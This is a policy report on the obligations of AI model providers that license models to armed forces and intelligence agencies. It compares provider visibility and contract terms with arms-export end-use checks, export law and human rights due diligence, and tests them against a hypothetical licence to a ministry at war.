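# Obligations of AI model providers toward military and security customers

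## How AI models reach armed forces and security agencies

Companies that build large AI models now license them to armed forces and intelligence agencies, often through other companies. In early 2026 Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, said that US national security agencies used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, among other things. Such work can lead to an airstrike or the surveillance of a household, and the people affected have no contract with anyone involved. What the company that developed the model (the provider) owes them depends partly on law and the norms of business conduct. It also depends a good deal on how much the provider can see of what its customer does, and whether it can stop a use it has forbidden. Both depend on how the model reaches the customer.

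### The chain from provider to agency

In November 2024, Anthropic joined with Palantir and Amazon Web Services to offer Claude to US defence and intelligence agencies, according to Open Magazine's *AI, Arms & the First Amendment*. Anthropic supplied the model, Amazon's cloud business supplied the computers, and Palantir, which makes data-analysis software, supplied the program analysts would use to work with Claude. Palantir's role was that of an integrator, a company that builds a model into a system and delivers that system to the military customer. Its best-known such system is the Maven Smart System, and the military used Claude mainly through it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*.

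The contracts follow the same links. The fullest public account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025). The companies whose platforms carried Claude to the Pentagon agreed to Anthropic's list of forbidden uses, and a Pentagon memorandum quoted by the court refers to Anthropic's contract with "our Prime contractor". On this route, the contractor agreed to the restrictions with Anthropic, and they applied to soldiers and analysts only as far as the contractor's own agreement with the Pentagon included them. Providers also sign with the Pentagon directly, as four did in July 2025, and one provider can hold both kinds of contract.

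An agency's own staff can read the prompts it sends to a model, subject to its internal rules. Anthropic could not read the Pentagon's prompts; the court found that the company had no direct view of how the Pentagon used its model. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg News he did not know whether the company's tools had played a part in a US airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. A cloud company runs the machines and an integrator writes the software around the model, so either could in principle keep a record of prompts. On a government network, though, the government decides who may open such a record, and there is little public evidence of what it allows.

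### Four forms of delivery

A provider can see the most about how customers use its model when it runs the model as its own service. Every prompt then goes to computers the provider controls and passes through its safety stack (the classifiers, filters and logs around the model). The commercial version of Claude works this way. Its safeguards can detect activity that Anthropic considers harmful as it happens, and can sometimes intervene. A provider can also close a customer's account. These controls apply to government users too. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial Claude, which refused some of its prompts until Anthropic and its partners arranged more suitable access.

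A government cloud is a set of data centres that a government has approved for its own sensitive material. The Pentagon grades these systems by "Impact Level". Level 5 is for sensitive but unclassified data, while levels 6 and 7 cover classified networks. The provider may still operate the model in a government cloud, especially if it also runs the cloud, as Google does for its Gemini models. But the government helps decide who can access the system and where the logs go, and the provider can see only as much of the model's use as the contract allows.

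A provider may be unable to see at all how its model is used on a classified network, which its ordinary staff cannot enter. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the arrangement for Claude Gov, the version that Anthropic made for national security customers. Anthropic handed the model to the Pentagon or to a prime contractor. Cloud companies and the Pentagon then tested it without Anthropic's supervision before approving it for use. A monitor gave prompts a risk score, but it could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores. Anthropic also could not alter the model or shut it down. The court therefore described Anthropic's restrictions on use as "a purely contractual limit".

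Anthropic told a federal appeals court in April 2026 that it had no visibility and no "kill switch", Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported. Anthropic had a motive to describe itself as powerless, since the Pentagon was accusing it of being able to sabotage military systems. But the Pentagon had every reason to contradict this and had the systems in its possession, and the court found that it had not rebutted Anthropic's evidence. That makes the finding about as solid as public evidence on a secret network is likely to get.

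Secrecy only partly explains why a provider may not know how its model is used. The court's findings concern Claude on Pentagon systems in general, and Anthropic couldn't see how the model was used because someone else ran it. Classification then makes it harder to learn about a use in other ways, such as a site visit or a conversation with a user. A provider can regain some visibility by placing its own staff with the customer. According to The Intercept, OpenAI's classified deployment allows company engineers to work alongside military staff, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations. These engineers may learn a lot, but they may not be allowed to share it with their employer.

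The last form is the downloaded model. The provider releases the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and anyone with the file can run and retrain the model on their own machines. The provider receives no data about this use, so it may never learn that a particular army is a user. After release, the provider's only remaining means of control are the licence terms and the decision whether to release the next model.

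A provider that has handed over a model to a classified network keeps some practical leverage, because the customer must return to it for newer versions. As the court explained, a Claude model cannot be updated like ordinary software; Anthropic has to train a new model to replace the old one. This leverage is weaker when the customer can switch to a competitor. By September 2026, little more than half a year after Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out, the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work from Claude to rival models, its technology chief Emil Michael told reporters, and all of the Palantir work had moved months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

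### The scale of military use

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on July 14, 2025, each worth up to $200 million. That figure is a ceiling, not a measure of what the Pentagon has spent. Contract documents that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit show that the companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes from logistics to "warfighting", and that they could receive briefings on military missions and threats. Such briefings could give a provider a fair idea of what its customer wants the model for, even if the provider can't see any prompts.

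The number of suppliers has since grown. In a letter to the defence secretary, US senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) lists eight companies that reached agreements for classified networks by May 1, 2026: SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. She complains that the Pentagon had disclosed almost nothing about the terms beyond the phrase "lawful operational use".

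Most military users access these models through GenAI.mil, a portal for unclassified work that the Pentagon opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reported the addition of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on August 31, 2026. Claude is absent because of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over usage limits. About 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors can use the portal, but reports differ on how many do. A Pentagon official quoted by Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, said on September 22 that 1.7 million people had used it since it opened, about half a million of them nearly every day. Within two days, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported more than 2 million users in a single week. The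 1.7 million figure is probably out of date, since Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, had reported nearly the same total at the start of July.

These large numbers are a poor guide to the potential harm. The Pentagon describes ChatGPT's use on the portal as document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. The Maven Smart System has far fewer users, a little over 100,000 according to Harper's reporting, but a mistake there could do much more harm. This difference in risk may shrink, because the Pentagon also plans to deploy the leading models across its secret and top secret networks.

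Outside the United States, the best-documented customer is Israel. Amazon and Google provide cloud services to the Israeli government and its armed forces under Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract, according to *When algorithms go to war*, an analysis by the Dutch peace organisation PAX. The contract is for cloud computing, not a model licence, but a military that rents computers can run AI models on them.

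### Acceptable-use policies

A provider's acceptable-use policy (Anthropic and others call it a "usage policy") sets out what customers may not do. It typically forbids things like fraud or help with weapons of mass destruction. The policy binds a customer only if the contract includes it, and the provider can rewrite the public version or agree on different terms with one customer.

Three leading providers have used these freedoms to allow military work. OpenAI's terms expressly banned "military and warfare" uses until the company removed the ban in 2024. In 2025 Google reversed a pledge not to offer its AI for surveillance or for technologies whose main purpose is to injure people. Anthropic kept its general policy for other customers but in 2024 began writing exceptions for selected government agencies into contracts, at first for lawful analysis of foreign intelligence. The U.S. District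 Court for the Northern District of California found that by January 2026 the terms for the Pentagon's platform partners also permitted offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. They still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Outsiders can spot a change to a provider's public terms more easily than an exception in a contract. Anyone could compare OpenAI's old terms with the new ones, and journalists did. A contract exception may stay hidden until it comes out through a court case or a records request, so a provider's public policy is weak evidence of what its military customers have agreed to.

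### Three sources of obligation

Contracts create the most definite obligations, but also the narrowest. An integrator that accepts a provider's acceptable-use policy has a duty to the provider to follow it, and a breach may entitle the provider to end the supply or claim damages. The family of someone killed in an unlawful strike ordinarily has no claim under that contract. The contract can also bind the provider, so one that has promised two years of service may not be free to withdraw when it becomes uneasy.

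The main text on expected corporate conduct is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under these principles, companies should carry out human rights due diligence, which means continually identifying, preventing and accounting for harm linked to their products, even when they have no contract with the final user. PAX and the campaign group Privacy International want companies to apply this process to military AI and to stop supplying AI for the use of force until binding rules exist. A company that ignores such standards may lose investors or staff or damage its reputation, but the standards do not give victims a right to sue.

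A court can hold a company criminally or civilly liable whether or not the company agreed to anything. The most relevant form of liability here is complicity, which is legal responsibility for helping another party commit a wrong and requires some degree of knowledge or intent. Knowledge is harder to prove when the provider has no logs of how its model was used, but a provider can also learn of a customer's conduct from a briefing or a public report.

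A use that the contract permits can still raise questions about due diligence and legal liability. Suppose a provider's policy allows a military to use the model in choosing targets, and the military does so carelessly. The provider could not object under the contract, but due diligence would still require it to ask what checks the military makes before firing. A court might later ask what the military told the provider.

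### The example licence

The following hypothetical case tests these obligations. A provider licenses its model to an integrator, which builds it into a system for the defence ministry of an allied foreign state that is at war. The system runs on the ministry's classified network under the terms that applied to Claude Gov, so the provider cannot see prompts or switch the model off. The provider's acceptable-use policy is part of both its contract with the integrator and the integrator's contract with the ministry.

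In month 6, a credible United Nations report links unlawful strikes to a unit that uses the model. The provider does not know whether anyone used the model to prepare the strikes. It can ask the integrator or the ministry, but it has no records of its own to check the answer against.

In month 9 the ministry asks to renew the licence and requests help with fine-tuning, which means training the model further on the ministry's own data to make it better at the ministry's tasks. Until then the provider could say that it had delivered a product before it knew of any wrongdoing. Now it would have to make a new decision on each request, knowing the UN report's findings. If it agreed to the fine-tuning, its own engineers would be improving the model for a ministry whose forces include that unit.

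## How arms exporters check end use, and what carries over to a model licence

Like the provider in the example licence, governments that export weapons have long wanted to find out what happens to an item once it is in another country's hands. They do this through end-use monitoring, which means checking, before or after delivery, that the declared user has the item and is using it as declared. The United States runs two such programmes. The State Department's Blue Lantern covers weapons that companies sell abroad under an export licence, and the Pentagon's Golden Sentry covers weapons that the US government sells or gives to other governments. The government is responsible for the checks in both programmes. A missile manufacturer fills in forms and answers questions, but it does not normally inspect its missiles abroad.

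Both programmes carry out section 40A of the Arms Export Control Act, which requires only "reasonable assurance", "to the extent practicable", that buyers respect the conditions of a sale.

### Blue Lantern and commercial sales

A Blue Lantern check can take place before the State Department grants a licence, between the licence and the shipment, or after delivery. A check often starts when a name on a licence application matches State's watch list of about 295,000 people and companies. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, officials reviewed 173,514 such matches and opened checks on more than 390 licences or applications in 82 countries, according to *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*, a summary of State's annual report by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. In a pre-licence check, officials try to establish that the foreign buyer exists and that the deal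 is genuine.

The buyer also signs an end-user certificate, stating who will use an item and promising not to pass it on. For classified items and what US rules call "significant military equipment", the US State Department uses a form called the DSP-83. The foreign buyer and the end user both sign it, and the department can also ask for their government's signature. Neither the buyer nor the end user may resell or re-export the items without the department's written approval. The same arms regulations also require approval for a new use, so a buyer whose vehicle was licensed for border patrol should ask before using it for something else.

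After delivery, officials can visit to confirm that the goods arrived and that the stated user is keeping them securely. The US State Department closed more than 350 end-use cases in fiscal year 2025 and judged 27% unfavourable. The share was more than one-third the year before, according to an earlier summary by Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Defense Export Checks Find Continued Problems*.

The most common reason for an unfavourable result in 2025 was that somebody refused to cooperate (55 cases). In 29 cases officials had derogatory information about the foreign party or thought it unreliable. They could not confirm the order or receipt of the goods in 20 cases, or the existence of the foreign party in nine. In five cases there was no secure storage. The total exceeds the roughly 95 unfavourable cases, presumably because one case can have several causes. Almost all of these causes concern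 whether the buyer is genuine and where the goods are. "Derogatory information" might include a record of abuses, but misuse of a delivered weapon is not listed as a separate cause.

State picks many of its cases because something about them looks suspicious, so the share of all US arms exports that are diverted is probably much lower than 27%.

When a check finds a problem, the State Department can deny the licence or return the application without action. It can also remove a party from the deal, update the watch list or refer the case to its compliance office. These measures work best before shipment, while the United States still has the weapon. After delivery, the penalty mainly affects the buyer's next application.

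### Golden Sentry and government sales

The Defense Security Cooperation Agency, which runs Golden Sentry, sets out the Pentagon's rules in *Chapter 8, End Use Monitoring (EUM)* of its manual. Each sale is an agreement between two governments, in which the buyer promises to use the items only for their intended purpose and to protect them about as well as the United States would. The buyer must also get written consent before transferring them to anyone else and let US officials observe how it uses them. Before the sale, US embassy staff assess whether the buyer can keep to these terms. For the most sensitive items, US military inspectors normally have to certify the storage site before any items go there.

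A buyer that wants to pass an item on applies to the State Department and must name the proposed recipient and, if known, the proposed use. The recipient's government must then give assurances of its own, which the manual describes as "generally non-negotiable". Congress gets 30 days' notice of larger transfers.

US officials monitor arms at two levels after delivery. Routine monitoring applies to everything and requires embassy officials to record at least one observation a quarter, which they can make while on other business. Enhanced monitoring applies to a shorter list of sensitive items, such as Stinger missiles and night-vision devices. Once a year, officials count these items by serial number and inspect the building that holds them.

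The criteria for the shorter list show that the programme is mainly meant to prevent the loss of sensitive items. An item qualifies if its loss would expose important US technology or cryptography, or if it is easy to carry and hide and terrorists might want it. The criteria do not include the risk that the authorised buyer will misuse the item. The programme is generally not concerned with use, but under the manual, officials are to keep informed about how the partner uses white phosphorus and cluster munitions in operations.

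The agency also sends teams from Washington to assess a country's compliance, and it tells the host well in advance. Advance notice does not impair a stock count, but it makes these visits a poor way to catch misconduct. If intelligence or another source suggests a violation, the agency's director can order a focused assessment of particular items, with no fixed timetable.

A country that substantially breaks its agreement becomes ineligible for further transfers until the president finds that the violation has stopped and receives assurances that it will not recur. In practice, the government rarely imposes this penalty. Unlike the State Department, the Pentagon does not seem to publish a yearly tally of its checks. In *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found 158 possible violations in the Pentagon's tracking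 system as of February 2025, most of them from 2019 onwards. The State Department had reported three violations to Congress since 2019, but could not show that it had decided whether most of the others met the legal test for reporting.

In 2022 an adversary obtained US items, including an anti-tank missile. The tracker held the missile's serial number and listed the case as closed in 2024, but the official responsible told GAO he had never investigated it. GAO also examined 12 incidents in 12 countries in detail and found that US officials had approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to those countries while the investigations were open. In at least one other case, State paused security assistance to a partner after confirming an unauthorised transfer. On this evidence, the main weakness is how officials respond to warnings, which better inspection would not fix.

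### Monitoring during a war

The example licence is for a ministry at war, and these checks work least well in wartime. The US embassy in Kyiv closed after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, and American officials did not resume limited inventories inside Ukraine until October. In December the Pentagon changed its rules to let a partner in a war zone count sensitive items itself and report the results.

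The DoD Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024) found that in June 2023, inventories were overdue for 60% of the items under enhanced monitoring, worth $1 billion. By May 2024 the share had fallen to 12%, worth $200 million, because of Ukraine's self-reporting and better American procedures. The Pentagon's database still had no inventory data for 30% of the weapons that came through other countries, because the two departments had not agreed on who should tell the relevant embassy offices about a transfer.

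This was a large improvement, though much of it came from Ukraine reporting on its own stocks. GAO's *Ukraine* (2024) found that the Pentagon had not assessed whether the modified approach worked. In March 2026, officials were still saying they would take steps to evaluate it. GAO also found that officials sometimes recorded weapons as delivered weeks before they reached Ukraine.

The Pentagon had records for 69% of the items under enhanced monitoring in Israel before the Gaza war, but for only 44% in November 2024, according to an inspector general's audit reported in *Over $13 billion in US military aid to Israel improperly tracked* (Noury, 2025). Officials could not track 42 deliveries, containing more than four million munitions, because Israeli forces had already deployed much of the equipment. The auditors blamed staff shortages and wartime conditions. The danger they described was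 mainly that adversaries could acquire US technology.

### Knowing where a weapon is and knowing how it was used

A buyer can break its promises by transferring a weapon, failing to keep it secure or using it for an unauthorised purpose. Inspectors can discover a missing missile by counting and can see a broken lock, but neither check shows what a bomb hit. Once a force has used a munition, there is nothing left to inspect, and even a perfect inventory records only that it was expended.

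Pentagon officials told auditors that Golden Sentry "is not designed to verify how recipients use equipment", according to GAO's *Northern Triangle* (2022). The programme checks custody and physical security, and officials said they relied mainly on third parties to learn of misuse. The audit covered Central America, where the Pentagon had given Jeeps to Guatemala. The Pentagon determined that Guatemalan authorities had in one case used them to intimidate US embassy officials. GAO recommended evaluating whether Golden Sentry gives reasonable assurance about how recipients use equipment. The Pentagon agreed, but in December 2025 it was still working with the State Department to set up the study.

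The Pentagon has also called the monitoring of operational use "not feasible", according to a senators' letter reproduced in Vote Smart's *Warren, Sanders, Lee Call on Departments of Defense and State*. It cited the volume of weapons, the lack of staff and access, and the danger to personnel. These are real obstacles, and most would apply to any exporter.

In 2023, State introduced a different kind of procedure, for reports that a foreign force may have harmed civilians with US weapons. Officials first determine whether a US weapon was involved, then consider what the incident means for policy, including whether it violated an agreement, and finally decide on a response. This is the closest thing in the US system to a check on use, but it depends on reports reaching State. When GAO recommended a way to bring in allegations from outside parties, State replied that considering them would be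 impractical.

Arms exporters learn of some incidents from outside reports. Of the 158 incidents in the Pentagon's tracker, US officials learned of 12 from news or social media, and foreign partners reported 15. The UN report in the example licence is therefore an ordinary way for a supplier to learn of misuse, and a provider that waited for evidence from its own inspection would be requiring more evidence than arms exporters usually have.

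### The Arms Trade Treaty and the EU's dual-use rules

Blue Lantern and Golden Sentry serve US policy. The Arms Trade Treaty, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 2013, is more directly about the people whom weapons may harm. It binds states, not companies. Article 6 forbids a state from authorising a transfer if it knows at the time that the arms would be used for genocide, crimes against humanity, attacks on civilians or certain other war crimes. The article also forbids transfers that would break a UN arms embargo.

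Article 7 of the Arms Trade Treaty covers exports that Article 6 does not forbid. The exporting state must assess whether the arms could be used to commit or facilitate a serious violation of international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) or of human rights law, among other harms. It must also consider measures to reduce the risk, and must refuse the export if an "overriding risk" remains. The treaty does not define "overriding", which leaves room for governments that want to approve a sale. If new information emerges after approval, Article 7 encourages the state to reassess the export but does not require it to.

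Article 11 deals with diversion, the transfer of an item to an unauthorised user or use. States must take measures to prevent it, for example by examining the parties to a deal or requiring end-user documents. The treaty therefore treats the risk that a buyer will misuse an item separately from the risk of diversion, and addressing one does not address the other.

The treaty does not apply directly to a general-purpose model, because it covers only conventional arms. It lists eight categories, from battle tanks to small arms, and Articles 6 and 7 also cover their ammunition and certain parts. The United States signed the treaty but has never ratified it, and in 2019 told the UN that it did not intend to become a party. A provider could still borrow the treaty's method by asking what it knows and what risk it sees each time it decides whether to supply a model.

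The European Union's dual-use regulation of 2021 is more relevant to AI, because it covers software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Making software available electronically to someone outside the EU counts as an export. Most of the regulation applies to a list of controlled items, but two provisions can also cover unlisted items.

Article 4 applies, among other cases, to military end use in a country under an arms embargo. The exporter needs authorisation if the authorities tell it that an item is or may be intended for such use, and must notify them if it knows that an item is. "Military end use" has a narrow meaning here, essentially incorporating an item into listed military goods or using it to make or maintain them. The military end-use provision would not affect exports to an allied ministry whose country is under no arms embargo.

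Article 5 covers cyber-surveillance items, which the regulation defines as products specially designed for covert surveillance of people through information and telecommunication systems. An unlisted item needs authorisation if the authorities tell the exporter that it may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. An exporter whose own due diligence shows that the item is intended for such use must notify the authorities. A general-purpose model would probably fall outside this rule because it is not specially designed for spying, but an integrator's product that uses the same model to sift intercepted calls might be covered. This distinction is sensible if a system's purpose is visible in its design, but the purpose of a large AI model may be visible only in the prompts.

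### US export law on weights and remote access

The United States briefly had an export control written for AI models themselves. In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the AI Diffusion Rule, which created a new control, 4E091. It would have required companies to get a licence, subject to exceptions, to export the weights of certain advanced closed-weight models. The threshold was 10^26 computing operations in training. The rule exempted models with openly available weights and closed models less powerful than the best open ones, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains.

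The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* also said that a cloud company helping certain foreign customers train a controlled model should ask whether they intended to export it. If they did, the company should apply for the licence itself or tell the customer to do so. The rule controlled where the weights might go, not what a lawful holder did with them.

Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule, but that month BIS told its officials not to enforce it, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The text remained in the regulations, and in mid-2026 Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) still described the withdrawal as informal. On November 19, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026)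 formally rescinded the regulations that implemented the rule, including the control on model weights. General restrictions on embargoed countries and blacklisted buyers still apply to a provider that sends weights abroad.

The November rule also controls remote access to computing power. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows that the centre will supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. If a data centre starts to serve such a customer after the chips are delivered, it must get a licence. Data centres that already served such customers before the rule have 90 days to get one. Data centres and chip exporters must also look into who owns their customers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes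 further licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion.

The new rule covers access to chips and is not a general control on access to the models that run on them. BIS has generally treated remote use of software hosted on the seller's computers as a service, not as an export of the software. A foreign ministry that prompts a model in a US data centre therefore receives answers but no exported weights. The rule is still a relevant precedent, because it makes the company that runs the computers responsible for knowing its customers after the sale. A provider that hosts its own model is in much the same position and could carry out a similar duty.

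### Each arms check and its nearest equivalent for a model

The table compares the main end-use checks on arms exports with what a provider could do under a model licence. The equivalents are possible contract terms and practices, not existing legal duties.

| Arms check | Nearest equivalent for a model | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Check on the buyer before a licence | The provider verifies the customer, the integrator and the planned uses before signing | The buyer may be genuine, but a general-purpose model reveals little about what it will do with it |
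| End-user certificate | Both contracts name the permitted units and uses | One model serves many uses, so the list is either very broad or soon out of date |
| Consent before retransfer | The contract forbids copying the weights or opening the system to another agency without consent | The original stays in place after copying, so nobody notices a loss |
| Annual count by serial number | The customer keeps a register of every installation | Copies are identical files with no serial numbers, and an unregistered copy looks like any other |
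| Inspection of the storage site | A security audit of the data centre | The provider's ordinary staff cannot enter a classified network |
| Routine observation after delivery | Review of usage logs | A hosting provider may see far more than an arms inspector; on a classified network it may see nothing |
| Focused assessment after a warning | Review of the logs for a particular unit and period | Somebody must have kept the logs, and the customer must agree to open them |
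| Ineligibility for further sales | The provider closes the account or withholds new models | Closing an account ends hosted use at once, but a copied model keeps working |

If a state transfers a missile, an inspector can find that it is missing. Model weights have no serial number and can be copied, so a ministry could give them to its intelligence service and still show the provider the original file, unchanged. The provider can mark each customer's copy with a hidden pattern, which may help it trace a leak once the leaked file turns up, but it cannot count copies it does not know about.

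An end-use certificate is also weaker for a language model because one model has many uses. An anti-tank missile has few purposes, so a statement of its end use is informative. One installation of a language model may translate a manual and rank possible targets on the same day. Permission for "intelligence analysis" could cover both summarising a foreign newspaper and selecting a house for a strike. The integrator can narrow the permitted uses somewhat by building separate applications with separate permissions, and the contract can then refer to each application.

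Model providers can sometimes monitor end use more closely than arms exporters can. A provider that hosts a model can, where its contract allows, see each request as it arrives and refuse it, while no arms exporter can follow a buyer's use of a weapon in such detail. "We cannot monitor operational use" is therefore a much better excuse for an arms exporter than for a provider running its own service. The provider can fairly say this only after it has agreed to hand the model over, and it could have considered the loss of monitoring before signing.

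### The example licence under these checks

If the provider in the example is American, putting the weights on the foreign ministry's own network is an export. The provider would probably not need a Commerce Department licence for the weights themselves, because the 2025 control is gone and the ministry belongs to an ally.

The State Department could still be involved, because its *End-use monitoring* regulation puts technical data and services, as well as weapons, under Blue Lantern. If the integrator's system has features designed for targeting, State might class it as a defence article, and the sale would need State's approval. The fine-tuning the ministry requests in month 9 might count as a defence service and need approval too. A system for searching documents would be less likely to count as a defence article, even if it ran on the same model.

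Now suppose every check is carried out and finds no problem. Officials confirm that the ministry exists and placed the order. The ministry signs a certificate, and an inspector finds the servers in a guarded building with no sign of an extra copy. The UN report on unlawful strikes still arrives in month 6. The unit it names belongs to the ministry, the declared user, so there has been no diversion, and custody checks could find nothing wrong before or after the strikes.

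The focused assessment is the most useful precedent for month 6. The contract could oblige the ministry, after a credible report, to review what the named unit asked the system during the relevant weeks and to share the findings with the integrator or the provider. The parties would have to agree in advance which records to keep and who may read them, since a ministry accused of war crimes has little reason to hand them over later. If the provider's staff lack clearance, the provider might be able to rely on a cleared reviewer or a technical substitute for inspection.

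Without such a term, the provider depends on the ministry's account. Self-reporting quickly cut the backlog of inventories in Ukraine, but American and Ukrainian officials could compare Ukraine's counts with a US database of serial numbers, and they found discrepancies. The provider has no list of prompts to check the ministry's answer against. It could check only whether the answer was consistent with the UN report and with anything the integrator knew.

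The request in month 9 gives the provider more influence than it had in month 6. Under US arms law, the usual time to impose a penalty is the next sale. The same is true here, because the provider cannot switch off the existing copy but can decline to renew the licence or fine-tune the model. GAO's $46 billion figure shows how easily a supplier can let new business proceed while an old question is open. A provider that wanted to avoid this could make both the renewal and the fine-tuning conditional on an answer about the strikes. Before relying on a refusal to renew, it should also check whether the contract requires the ministry to delete the weights when the licence ends. Even if it does, the provider would have trouble proving that the ministry had complied.

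### Sales to a provider's own government

All of these controls begin when something crosses a border or passes to a foreign user. Golden Sentry covers items that the United States transfers to foreign partners, and Blue Lantern covers exports under the arms regulations. The Arms Trade Treaty covers international transfers, and the EU regulation mainly covers exports from the Union. When a US provider delivers a model to the Pentagon for use by US forces, or a French provider sells one to the French army, there is no foreign end user to check.

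The Pentagon asks foreign governments for assurances that it does not owe to its own suppliers. A foreign government must get US consent before it puts an American weapon to a new use. If a US command passes a model to another command, or starts using it for targeting after months of using it for paperwork, no export rule requires the command to ask or tell the provider. Congress, inspectors general, military lawyers and the courts can examine what US forces do, but they have no general duty to report to the provider, and secrecy may prevent them from doing so.

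A provider could try to obtain similar protections by contract: named users, consent before a new agency gets access, and a review of records after a credible allegation. Nothing in export law would stop the Pentagon from agreeing. But an arms-exporting government has a legal power to demand such terms and can withhold the next shipment, often from a buyer with few alternatives. A company selling to its own government has only its bargaining position. The Pentagon's quick move from Claude to rival models suggests that this position can be weak when competitors offer easier terms.

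## Human rights due diligence by suppliers of arms and AI

Unlike export controls, the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights give a company its own responsibility to respect human rights, wherever its customer is. A US provider therefore has the same responsibility when it licenses a model to the Pentagon as when it licenses one to a foreign ministry. The principles are not binding, but several countries have passed similar laws, and the principles are the usual standard for judging what a supplier should have done.

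### The steps of due diligence

Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights and their official commentary, a company should assess how its business harms or might harm human rights, act on the findings, track whether that worked, and tell outsiders what it did. It should also publish a policy, approved by its most senior managers, on what it expects of staff and business partners. The assessment has to cover risks to people outside the company, so a memo covering only the lawsuits or bad press that a military contract might bring would not be enough.

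The company should assess the risks before it enters a relationship with a customer, and again before any major decision, when conditions around the customer change, and periodically in between. It should start early, because the terms of a contract can raise or lower the risk. For a model provider, the best time to start is before it agrees where the model will run and who will keep the logs.

The company should also consult the people it might harm. A military supplier can rarely do this, because many of those people live on the other side of a front line and the customer will not say whom it is watching. The commentary suggests consulting independent experts instead, including human rights defenders. These experts may know a good deal about a force's earlier strikes, but they probably know little about the software used in them.

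### Causing, contributing to and being linked to harm

How a company should respond to a harm depends on its involvement. If it causes the harm through its own conduct, for instance by leaking the files of people under surveillance, it should stop that conduct and help remedy the harm.

A company contributes to a harm when it helps or encourages someone else to cause it. The OECD's guidelines for multinational companies (2023) also use this category, but only for substantial contributions, meaning activities that cause, facilitate or incentivise another party's harmful act. A provider would probably meet this test if it tuned a model to produce more targets per hour for an army it knew was bombing indiscriminately. It should then end its contribution, use its influence to reduce any remaining harm and help to provide a remedy for the victims.

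A harm can also be directly linked to a company's product through a business relationship, even if the company did not contribute to it. An army might use an ordinary translation model on intercepted calls and then unlawfully kill one of the callers. The provider would not owe the family a remedy under the principles, but it should try to prevent this from happening again. The same applies if the provider sold the model through an integrator.

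It is hard to say when a provider of a general-purpose model goes from being linked to a harm to contributing to it, and the provider has an interest in calling everything a link. Under the Guiding Principles, a company's activities include its omissions, and the OECD notes that a company's relationship to a harm may shift as events unfold and as the company does more or less about the risk. A provider might be only linked to a first unlawful strike but contributing to the fifth if it kept sending new versions of the model without asking any questions.

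In both texts, leverage means the ability to change the wrongful practices of the party causing harm. A company that has leverage should use it, and one that lacks it should try to gain it, for example by offering training or working with other suppliers. If that fails, the company should consider ending the relationship, taking into account any harm that leaving would do. It does not always have to leave, but if it stays while the abuse continues, it should be able to show what it is doing in response and accept the reputational, financial or legal consequences.

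Model providers might benefit most from working together. The Pentagon could not have replaced Claude so quickly if every rival had asked for the same terms. Providers would need legal advice first, because competitors that agree on terms of sale may break competition law.

### What armed conflict adds

Due diligence should be more thorough where the risk of grave abuse is higher. *Business, human rights and conflict-affected regions* (2020), a report by the UN-appointed experts of the Working Group on Business and Human Rights, explains what this "heightened" due diligence involves. The triggers it lists include war, weak civilian control of the security forces, past atrocities for which no one has been held accountable, and new emergency laws. A provider may therefore need to apply the stricter standard to a customer whose country is at peace.

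The UN Development Programme (UNDP) guidance *Heightened Human Rights Due Diligence* (2022) explains that heightened due diligence covers a company's effect on the conflict as well as on people's rights. The Working Group recommends that a company first identify the causes of the conflict, then map the main actors and their capacity for violence, and finally work out how its product might change relations between them. If a model speeds up target selection, the provider should ask whether the customer will strike more often, as well as whether each strike will be lawful. UNDP's *Training Facilitation Guide* (2026) adds a later step, checking the company's planned safeguards with the people concerned and against its analysis of the conflict.

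The Working Group also advises companies to plan their exit in advance, because the need to leave rarely arises suddenly. For a model on a classified network, the plan would have to deal with the copy that remains there after the provider leaves.

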